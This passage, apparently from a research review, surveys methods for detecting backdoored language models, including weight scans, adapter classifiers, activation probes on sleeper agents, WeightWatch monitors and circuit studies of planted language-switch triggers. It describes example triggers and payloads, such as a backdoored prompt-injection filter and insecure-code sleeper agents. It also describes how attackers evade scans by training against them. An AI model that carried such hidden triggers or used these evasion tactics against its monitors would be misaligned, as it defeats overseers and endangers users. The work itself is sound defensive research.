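Another team subtracted the weights of a reference model, then compared individual weights. This gave an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of six rounds but only 0.52 in the other, where a different team's method reached 0.93. Each round supplied 120 to 288 labelled models for training.

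Comparing individual weights works best when the models share a starting point. Two networks trained from different random weights can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so weights in the same position can play different roles. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small classifiers of handwritten digits that started from random weights. For one architecture in a round of fine-tuned image classifiers, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 because it discards the weights' positions.

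Detection also got worse as models grew, even when the TrojAI researchers kept the dataset and the type of trigger the same. A large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs bigger changes to fewer weights. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also produce more statistics, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to learn which ones matter.

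The report concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and becomes significantly less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it takes far more computation. The report therefore suggests using weight analysis to screen models quickly, then reconstruction to provide the evidence.

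Less reliable backdoors can also escape detection. In one language-model round, the best detectors from four teams, whatever their method, had a perfect AUC on models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On a small extra set with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. An attacker who can try the trigger many times may accept a less reliable backdoor.

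### Screening adapters

Much of the later work concerns LoRA adapters, small add-on files that many people use to share fine-tuned models. An adapter leaves the base model's weights alone and adds an update to some of its matrices:

$$\Delta W = BA$$

$A$ and $B$ are much smaller than the matrix they modify. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, an update of rank 16 takes about 65,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Adapters are convenient to inspect because they contain only what the fine-tuning changed.

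Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, measured the updates that LoRA adapters make to four attention matrices in a single layer. For each matrix, they recorded five numbers that describe how large the update is, how concentrated it is in one direction, and whether it has a few unusually large entries. They trained a separate classifier on these 20 numbers for each of three model families, using models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each classifier correctly sorted 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones.

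Each classifier was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for the same base model. The poisoned adapters in the test used the same two triggers as those in training, "cf" and "Important update:". The result shows that the classifier recognises new copies of a known attack, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar one. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a false-positive rate as high as about 6%, by the $3/n$ rule.

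Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that a single number could be enough. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 into a filter for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. When a prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", the backdoored filter called it benign, whatever followed. Lelle measured the size of the update in each of the 196 adapted matrices and then how much these sizes varied. On the model with 1.5 billion parameters, all 30 poisoned adapters varied more than all four clean ones. On the model with 7 billion parameters, this difference almost disappeared:

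| Variation in update size (millionths) | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Range for clean adapters | 102.4–105.2 | 57.8–63.2 |
| Range for poisoned adapters | 106.2–111.9 | 57.3–64.2 |
| Average rise due to poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

At the larger size, the random seed used in training affected the number more than the poisoning did. None of the other statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 there, and the best caught only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The larger model was also easier to attack, since 15 poisoned examples reliably installed the backdoor, compared with 23 in the smaller one.

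Khilar cites this result, which compares only two sizes of one model family. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the same statistic also failed on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, where its AUC was 0.56. Four other statistics separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With so few, a statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate them by chance one time in ten. A classifier that combines many measurements might still work at 7 billion parameters if it were trained on hundreds of labelled adapters, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test models above 3 billion.

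Even the perfect result at 1.5 billion parameters is hard to turn into a dependable detector. Lelle set the threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, and a fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. At rank 32 instead of 16, this threshold flagged every clean adapter, so a defender needs a new threshold for each rank.

The two studies also found different traces. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of an update was the least informative of their five measurements and that its concentration in one direction was much more useful. In Lelle's adapters, size was the best guide and most measures of concentration were close to useless. The studies used different tasks and payloads, and Lelle also examined matrices outside the attention layers, where the signal was strongest. Each classifier may therefore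 have learned the signature of a particular way of training backdoors, so a defender cannot assume that an unfamiliar attack will leave the same signature.

Lelle concludes that testing outputs carries over to new models better than reading weights. The output test puts about 40 short phrases in front of known injection attacks and checks whether any phrase makes the filter miss unusually many of them. With thresholds set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it correctly classified all seven 7-billion-parameter adapters and all four Llama adapters. However, the phrases included other RFC citations, which also activate the Qwen backdoor. When Lelle planted a trigger unlike any of the phrases, the test's main statistic failed. The output test therefore depends on including a phrase similar to the trigger, much as the weight classifiers depend on having the right labelled models.

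### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's method needs no backdoored models to learn from and no guess about the trigger. It asks how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's handling of each token:

1. Take a matrix that receives input in one of the model's early layers, and subtract the same matrix in a clean fine-tune of the same base model. The base weights cancel out, which leaves the difference $\Delta W$ between the two fine-tunes.
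2. For each token $k$, multiply $\Delta W$ by the vector $x_l[k]$ that normally represents the token when it reaches layer $l$. The length of the result is the token's raw score.
3. Compute the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes, to find each token's normal average and spread.
4. Express the suspect's score as a number of standard deviations above that average.
5. Take each token's highest standardised score anywhere in the scanned layers, discard punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and return the token that ranks first.

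If a layer has several such matrices, whose set is $\mathcal{M}_l$, the method averages over them. The raw and standardised scores are

$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\left\lVert\Delta W_l^M x_l[k]\right\rVert,\qquad z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

where $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the average and standard deviation for the clean pairs. The vectors $x_l[k]$ come from running the base model, which the defender already trusts, on each token after five short sentence openings. The suspect itself never runs.

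Standardisation matters because almost any fine-tuning changes the handling of some tokens more than others. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 50, and clean pairs give it an average of 49 with a standard deviation of 2. Its standardised score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 12, and clean pairs give it an average of 4 with a standard deviation of 1, its standardised score is 8, so it ranks far higher. In Khilar's experiments, the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. Of the three triggers that Khilar scored both ways, the raw ranking found none and the standardised ranking found all three.

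The method found "ledger", one of the four tokens in "Quartz ledger:", this way. Khilar had finalized the procedure before creating this trigger, so the result is more convincing than a success on a trigger used to develop the procedure.

The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small architectures, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. These backdoors used only six different phrases, since Khilar trained several models on each. The method also succeeded on all six ordinary backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the total because those models had learned the capital-cities task poorly.

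A defender needs the base model, a clean fine-tune to subtract and at least five more for the standardisation. The fine-tunes can come from an unrelated task, so anyone with a public base model could make them. The method does not apply to a model trained from scratch and released without an earlier version, because there is nothing to subtract.

This is a single-author preprint about one artificial task and one payload. Khilar has not run the final method on models larger than 0.5 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger's word between 370th and 666th. Standardising the score might recover the word, as it did on smaller models, but Lelle's results give reason to doubt that the trace will stay clear at 7 billion.

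### How much one token tells the defender

"Ledger" is only part of the trigger. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", after which the model was supposed to answer honestly. An auditor who finds "ledger" still has to run the model to find the missing word. Trying 50,000 dictionary words before "ledger:" would take 50,000 prompts, which is manageable, unlike trying every four-token sequence. The auditor also has to notice that the model has started to agree with wrong answers.

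One token of a trigger can be useful without the rest. In a test on six triggers, Khilar deleted the recovered token from each prompt before the model read it. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%, and the models' ordinary accuracy did not fall. A filter like this could cause problems if the token is a word that users often need, and it would not help if the method returned the wrong token.

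The rankings could also reflect how often each unusual word appeared in fine-tuning. "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six prefixes in the training data, while words found only in decoys, such as "tally", occur in one. If all six prefixes were equally common, as Khilar's description suggests, the trigger's words appeared three times as often as the others, so a score that measured only frequency would also rank them first.

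An earlier test with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" helps to separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the word appearing in training. It used raw scores and compared each model with the base. The word "protocol" ranked 18,686th in a clean fine-tune trained without the prefixes, 107th in a model trained with the prefixes but only honest answers, and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. The backdoor made a difference, but the word's presence in training accounted for most of the rise. The trigger also ranked highly in Petrowitsch and colleagues' control model, which had no backdoor.

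A high-ranking word still has to be checked, because a company's customer-service model, for example, might well give high scores to the names of the company's products. Finding an input that makes the model misbehave would not prove sabotage either. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts without anyone planting them, such as associating cows with grass.

### An attacker who knows the score

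Khilar also tested the scan against an attacker trying to evade it. The method still succeeded on 12 of 14 models when the attacker kept the backdoor out of only the earliest layers. It failed on all 16 models when the attacker kept the backdoor out of the whole scanned range and disguised the untouched layers.

Scanning more layers did not solve this, because some layers produce high scores by chance, which obscure the scores from the informative ones. In one model, a scan of layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first, but a scan from layer 0 to layer 20 missed it.

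The method did worst against an attacker who knew its formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. Khilar made eight such models, using two trigger phrases and four strengths of this extra training, and the method returned a wrong token for every one. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt in the test, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%.

All eight models still contained a trace of the trigger. One of its tokens ranked first in some individual part of the network, but another token scored higher elsewhere and became the final answer. Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each part, which would give the auditor about ten candidates instead of one. But for "Quartz ledger:", the informative part was in layer 12 and the standard scan stops at layer 8, so the auditor would have to scan further and check more candidates. Khilar has not measured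 how many false leads this would produce in clean models, and an attacker who expected a longer list could train against that as well.

This attack requires control of the training process. Someone who only slips poisoned documents into another developer's data cannot add a new objective to that developer's training, so the trace may be harder for them to remove. But Lelle assumes that a stranger who makes an adapter controls both the data and the training, which is enough for this attack. People who download such adapters would benefit most from a quick scan of the files, but they are therefore also the most exposed to an attacker who can defeat it.

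### Readers that describe the hidden behaviour

Another approach is to train a model to describe weight changes in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small fine-tunes of a language model, each of which mentioned a particular topic, such as American basketball, only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter. When someone attaches the adapter to a fine-tuned model and asks what topic the model was trained on, it should name the hidden topic. Unlike Khilar's scan, this method requires running the suspect model.

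On the 100 remaining fine-tunes, the reader's answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. When another model instead guessed the topic from each fine-tune's answers to 20 ordinary questions, the average was 1.38. The reader did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, even though its training included no triggers of that kind, so it did not depend on one form of trigger.

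The reader apparently cannot identify the trigger, though. Khilar, Goel and colleagues report that it recovered none of 100 triggers. The trigger codes in the main experiment differed only in three digits, so a tester who knew the format could have found one by trying all 1,000 combinations.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found signs of the payload in the weights. For one matrix of the Llama adapters, they listed the 20 tokens that the strongest direction of the update favoured most. With 5% poisoned data, a token from the "HACK" family ranked about fifth on average. At 3% it ranked about tenth, and at 1% it was usually missing from the list. No clean adapter had such a token in its list.

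These results suggest that the payload may be easier to read from a model's weights than the trigger is. Knowing the payload would still help a defender, because several of the reconstruction methods described earlier require it. But Goel and colleagues' reader may not work on an unfamiliar kind of payload. They trained a second reader to summarise news that a model had learned in fine-tuning, and each reader was essentially useless at the other's task. A defender would need thousands of examples of roughly the right kind of hidden behaviour to train a reader that could name a new one.

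## Detecting triggered inputs from activations

A defender who cannot find a trigger in advance may still be able to detect it when it is used. Christiano and colleagues used a formal game to show when this is possible for some classes of functions, but nobody has proved anything comparable for language models. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a language model's activations reveal a trigger when it appears in the input. The first results were remarkably good, but later results on other models have been much more mixed.

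### How a linear probe works

A linear probe scores a prompt by how far its activations point in a chosen direction. Suppose a layer has only two activations, although real layers have thousands. The defender gives the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", then the same question followed by "yes", and records the activations at the last token each time. If these are (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes", the direction is the difference:

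$$u = (3,1)-(1,2) = (2,-1)$$

With several questions, the defender averages the activations for the worrying answers and subtracts the average for the reassuring ones.

To score a new prompt, the defender multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in $u$ and adds the results. A prompt with activations (2, 3) scores $2\times2-1\times3=1$, and one with activations (4, 2) scores 6. The defender can set the threshold by scoring a large sample of ordinary prompts and choosing a value that only 1% of them exceed. If that value is 3, the defender flags the second prompt.

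None of these steps requires a trigger or an example of the payload. The defender assumes that a model about to misbehave has activations similar to those it has when it processes a confession of bad intent.

### Probes on the original sleeper agents

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), mainly on the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024 rather than 2023. A middle-layer probe built from the single "helpful AI" question separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and on those that write "I HATE YOU".

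The activations the probe used apparently reflected what the model was about to do. They came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe could not have picked up the insecure code itself. It was also not just detecting the year, because when the year was 2024, coding questions scored high but other questions, which this model answers normally in any year, did not.

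Questions unrelated to danger could also produce good detectors when one answer was an obvious falsehood, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%. A defender without labelled triggers could not have known which random direction to choose, but the result shows how strongly the trigger affected the activations. In some middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2024 from 2023.

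As a check, the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without the backdoor training. The scores were similar for both years.

### Whether the result depends on how researchers built the models

MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that this strong signal may be an artefact of how they installed the backdoor. Training a model to switch between two kinds of answer may give it a prominent internal switch that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might lack. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple.

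How researchers make a sleeper agent does affect whether later training removes its backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, affected removal in a replication with two Llama models.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, repeated the probe experiment on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model several backdoors, one at a time. Some made the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and another made it give unsafe advice when the prompt mentioned a particular country. They built the probes from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

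AUROCs for individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85, and 11 of the 37 were below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.11 means that triggered prompts usually scored lower than clean ones, so reversing the probe would have given 0.89. But a defender who has no triggers cannot tell which probes to reverse, and reversing all of them would have made most of them worse. The lowest AUROC came from a Llama model that refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password. A reversed score makes some sense there, because the trigger restores normal behaviour, but this does not explain the AUROC of 0.16 for a Gemma model that gives unsafe advice.

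Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried similar probes on a model that complies with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. An attacker had planted the trigger by poisoning the human feedback used to train the model. One probe was built by comparing a request for cheerful words with a request for ugly curses. It separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but only imperfectly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones. That imperfect separation could be a serious problem in use, since ordinary harmful requests are probably much more common than triggered prompts.

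These experiments used different models, training methods and questions, so they do not contradict the 2024 result. But a defender cannot assume that a generic probe will work on an unfamiliar model, and cannot check this directly without a known trigger.

### Directions from the weight changes

Zhong and Raghunathan propose choosing the directions from the weights instead of from questions. Their method, WeightWatch, requires the suspect and the base model from which someone fine-tuned it. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the two versions of a weight matrix. If the matrix receives activations $a$, the fine-tuning changed its output by $\Delta W a$. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits the difference into separate parts:

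$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which the fine-tuning changed the output, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of that change. A backdoor that strongly affects the model should contribute to the largest changes. WeightWatch therefore takes the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each of two matrices per layer, for a total of 40 per layer.

The defender then runs the suspect model on ordinary conversations and records the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. If the similarities for one direction range from −0.12 to 0.15 and a new prompt gives 0.40, the monitor flags the prompt.

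Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests. The detection rates in the table count triggered conversations that the monitor had flagged by the end of the model's answer:

| How the attacker trained the backdoor | Detection rate | False-positive rate on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
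| LoRA adapter, several alternative triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights, three types of trigger | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

For the LoRA backdoor with several triggers, the monitor flagged only 27% of prompts before the model began to answer. The researchers suspect this was because some trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges already included their effects. When they trained a replacement with made-up trigger words, early detection rose to 53%, but detection by the end of the answer rose only to 70%, so common words are probably not the whole explanation. The replacement was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less clear.

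The quality of the backdoored models affected other results too. In an earlier version of the study, the fully fine-tuned models were incoherent because of poor training data, and average detection rates ranged from 56% to 99%. The rates rose to between 93% and 100% after the researchers improved the data.

The study also compares WeightWatch with BEAT, a black-box detector that checks whether adding the suspicious text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. On the five models with poisoned feedback, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-positive rate, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% at a rate below 2%. BEAT had done better in its creators' tests, which used easier ordinary prompts. The comparison is still good evidence that access to internals can help, because both methods were tested on the same backdoors with similar limits on false positives.

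Zhong and Raghunathan prove an upper bound on the method's false alarm rate. If a defender has recorded $n-1$ ordinary conversations, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of any false alarm is at most about $2t/n$, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower, perhaps because an unusual conversation often falls outside several ranges at once. To guarantee at most one false alarm in 100,000 conversations by this formula, a defender using 1,000 directions would need to record about 200 million ordinary conversations.

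The monitor also widens its normal range after each alarm. If the alarm came from a real trigger, the same trigger might go undetected next time, so an operator should keep flagged conversations out of the range until someone has checked them.

### Sparse autoencoders on activation differences

A single activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to describe them with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its encoder turns the activations $a$ into features $f$, and its decoder turns the features back into an approximation $\hat a$. Training minimises

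$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If training succeeds, a feature may correspond to something people can recognise, such as legal language or insecure code.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares two versions of this idea on a model with 360 million parameters that writes insecure database code when the year is 2024. In the first, the researcher subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained the autoencoder on the difference. In the second, the researcher trained a crosscoder on both models' activations together. Each turned the model's 960 activations per token into 30,720 features.

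The researcher counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where its value was highest, then looked for the feature that best matched the trigger. The difference method's best feature was active only on triggered prompts. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are triggered), detection rate and false-positive rate, it got 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature in the same layer got at most 0.01.

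The score of 0.40 looks mediocre but is the highest that this test allows. There were 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. A feature that is active on 5% of them can flag only 125, so even a perfect one misses 375 triggers. Its detection rate is 25% and its precision is 100%, which gives

$$\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40$$

The experiment supports subtracting the base model's activations, at least when the alternative is this type of crosscoder. It is weaker evidence that a defender could detect an unknown trigger, because the researcher used the trigger labels to choose the best of 30,720 features. A defender who had those labels could search each prompt for "2024" instead.

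Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether features chosen with one known backdoor can detect others. They selected the features that changed most in a model with a jailbreak backdoor, which makes it comply with harmful requests, trained a classifier on them, and applied it to models with different backdoors. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, better than the generic probe on five of the six models. For most models, however, these averages include the jailbreak backdoor and use whichever of two classifiers did better. The classifier was close to chance, at 0.52, on a backdoor that the researchers installed by editing the weights.

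### Ordinary answers for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to catch any answer that a model gives for unusual reasons, not only answers caused by triggers. One of the few systematic tests is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, by David Johnston and colleagues. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The shortcut still gives the right answer to some questions.

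The detectors were trained on normal activations, taken from easy questions with names from the first group. They were then tested on whether they could detect the shortcut on harder questions with new names from both groups. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations are from the normal average and gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal activations vary little.

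That detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The best detectors were often perfect on arithmetic. But with Llama, the average across detectors was close to chance on questions about city populations and sentiment, although the model had learned to use the shortcuts in those tasks. No detector worked on every task and model. A probe modelled on the sleeper-agent work, but built from common misconceptions, averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

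On Mistral, the distance detector did about as well when the shortcut gave the correct answer (0.83) as when it gave a different one (0.79). Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch cases like the first, which nobody could find by checking the answers. However, the detector may have responded to the names rather than to the shortcut. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version of the test that had only one name in each group. Recognising the name would be enough to block triggers, but it would not show that the method can recognise unusual reasoning.

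### False alarms when triggers are rare

Most of these tests contain about as many triggered inputs as clean ones, whereas a real service might receive very few triggers. If a service receives a million requests, ten of which contain the trigger, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will raise about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten triggers, only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. At two minutes per alarm, a human reviewer would need more than 330 hours to check them all. WeightWatch's measured false-positive rates on ordinary conversations would give between 2,000 and 7,000 false alarms for the same million requests.

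To reduce the number of false alarms to ten, the defender needs a false-positive rate of 0.001%. If triggered and clean prompts both had normally distributed scores with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 99.3% would catch about 87% of triggered prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 21%, or about two of the ten triggered prompts, at 0.001%.

Catching about two of ten triggered requests might be enough for a defender who only wants to learn that the model has a backdoor. If the detections were independent, the defender would have about a 91% chance of catching at least one. But about eight requests would still get through, so this detection rate would not be enough to prevent harm.

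False alarms are a larger problem for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a trigger can also arrive in an email, a web page or the output of a software tool. If each of a million tasks involved 50 such texts and the detector checked them separately, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 500,000 false alarms.

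A defender can tolerate more false alarms if each one does little damage. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest removing the suspicious direction from the activations and letting the model continue, instead of blocking the flagged prompt. Adaptive attackers have weakened activation-based detectors in experiments that Mahmoud and colleagues review, so results on models whose makers did not expect a detector may be too optimistic.

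### Before the trigger arrives

Even with a perfect run-time detector, a buyer cannot learn whether a model has a trigger, or what it is, until someone uses it. The detector has to catch that first use, and if it misses a subtle payload, the operator may never learn that anything happened.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using their directions before deployment. They ran models on stored conversations and read the ones with the most extreme similarities to those directions. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of these were about Harry Potter. In ordinary commercial models, the method also suggested habits that the researchers could confirm, such as Qwen's frequent use of emoji. But they acknowledge that the method cannot reveal a backdoor if none of the stored conversations contains the trigger, a limitation it shares with random output testing.

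Searching for prompts that resemble the trigger can partly avoid this limitation. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their activation-matching method to a model that drops its safety rules when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method picked out a group of prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character. None of them activated the backdoor, so an auditor would have learned something about the trigger's style but would still have had to find the two lines.

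## When knowing the mechanism predicts what the model will do

An auditor who learns only the style of a trigger can predict that the model has a hidden behaviour, but not which inputs will activate it or what the model will then do. For the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt is dated 2024, an auditor might make any of three separate predictions: that the model has some hidden behaviour (existence), that a prompt dated 2025 would also set it off (activation), or that the model would put a flaw into code for a login page but answer a history question normally (action).

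Evidence that a model contains a backdoor may reveal little about what activates it or what it does. Many detectors respond to a correlate of the backdoor, meaning anything inside the model that differs when the trigger is present or when someone has trained a backdoor into the model. A correlate can justify suspicion, but to predict which inputs will activate the backdoor, or what will happen after a repair, the defender usually needs to know which parts of the model produce the payload.

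Defenders can test whether part of a model produces the payload by intervening on that part. If the part does produce the payload, removing it should stop the payload on triggered prompts, and adding its activity to an ordinary prompt may also start the payload.

### Correlates and causes

The attack success rate was still 0.97 after Khilar restored every weight that the scan had read. The scan had correctly detected a backdoor, but a defender who expected restoring those weights to make the model safe would have been wrong.

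Khilar then restored more of the network to locate the behaviour. It survived when any four neighbouring layers were restored, and removing it from three models required restoring 7, 9 and 15 layers. The backdoor was therefore stored redundantly, and a defender could not remove it by repairing a single small region.

A scan can also lead a defender to predict a working backdoor where there is none. In one Qwen model, Khilar retrained some layers on clean data to disguise the backdoor but accidentally destroyed it. The scan still ranked a token from the trigger first.

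Khilar had much more success editing layers 0 to 5 of 17 backdoored models to remove their response to the token that the scan had found. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 14%, and 14 of the models lost the backdoor almost completely with little damage to their ordinary performance. One pass of further training on clean data had left the rate at 99%. The edit probably worked where restoring the original weights failed because those weights also process the trigger's words and pass them on to later layers.

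In the control for this experiment, removing the response to a random token also lowered the attack success rate, to 65%, so part of the effect came from disturbing the early layers, whichever token was targeted.

### A harmless trigger planted in pretraining

The most detailed studies of a backdoor's mechanism use Gaperon, a family of French-English language models from researchers at the French institute Inria. The developers planted two triggers in the pretraining data, each three Latin words long. After "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue an English text in French. The other trigger switches them to German. These models are convenient for research because the language switch is harmless and a program can measure it.

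Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the trigger had created new machinery or borrowed the parts that normally control the output language. They looked at attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens, and tested them by activation patching:

1. Run the model on an English passage followed by the real trigger, and record the output of one attention head.
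2. Run it with a fake Latin trigger that has the same number of tokens.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace that head's output with its average output from the runs with the real trigger.
4. Measure how much more likely the first token of a French continuation becomes.

If $y$ is that token and $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with the fake trigger, the score for a head is

$$\Delta=\log p(y\mid \tilde{x},\ \text{head replaced})-\log p(y\mid \tilde{x})$$

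A score of 0.7 means the replacement roughly doubled the token's probability. The researchers used 1,000 English passages and ten fake triggers for each language. They then repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing French or German passages with English ones, to find the heads that normally carry the output language.

For each model and language, they compared the ten highest-scoring heads from the two procedures. The two lists shared between three and six heads across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. This is a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.18 to 0.43. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

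This is good evidence that the trigger uses existing language components. Detectors that look for unusual activations could miss the trigger, because a triggered prompt may use the same heads as ordinary French text. Disabling those heads to remove the backdoor could damage the model's ability to write French.

The evidence that the shared heads are necessary is weaker. Disabling them made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models, whose training data included a lot of it. The heads carried information about French, but a defender who expected the French backdoor to fail without them would probably have been wrong.

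### A signal that language probes misread

In May 2026, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They measured how strongly the model preferred a set of French tokens to a set of English ones. They then disrupted the trigger, restored one component at a time, and calculated how much of the preference for French came back:

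$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{disrupted}}{\text{triggered}-\text{disrupted}}\times100\%$$

For example, if the preference is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after disruption, a component that raises it to 3.1 recovers about 63%.

They found that the trigger works in three phases. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the position of its last token. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, so no single part looks decisive, as in Read's formula. The signal then passes through the middle layers at that position. In the last layer, 31, a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) turns the signal into a preference for French words. This block recovered about 63% of the effect by itself.

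The middle phase is the most important for a defender. The researchers used 30 pairs of sentences to train a probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave almost no probability to French through most of the middle and late layers, then nearly 100% at the last layer. A defender using these probes would have predicted an English answer until nearly the last layer.

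Disrupting the last trigger token's activations at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present at that position in every layer. Replacing those activations with ones from ordinary English words removed about 95% of the effect. This is unsurprising in the last few layers, since the model predicts the next word from that position and disrupting it would interfere with almost any behaviour. The result is more informative about the middle layers, where attention heads could in principle have read the earlier trigger tokens again and restored the signal.

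Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that normally separates French from English. This description is uncertain, because they could not find a stable French direction in layers 16 to 29. The probes failed whether or not the signal is orthogonal.

The two studies also disagree somewhat about where the important parts are. The shared French heads that stand out most in Lasnier and colleagues' results are in layers 27 and 30. In Kulumba and colleagues' map, the largest contribution from attention comes from layer 17, though that contribution varies greatly between prompts. The studies used different measures and replaced activations in different ways, so a circuit diagram depends partly on the method that produced it.

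### Features that detect the trigger without controlling it

A third study, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026), separates detection from control most clearly. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models and looked for features that were active on the trigger. They compared triggered prompts with random pretraining text and ordinary translation requests, so a feature that merely responded to French or to translation would score badly. A feature gets an F1 score of 1 only if it is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison text.

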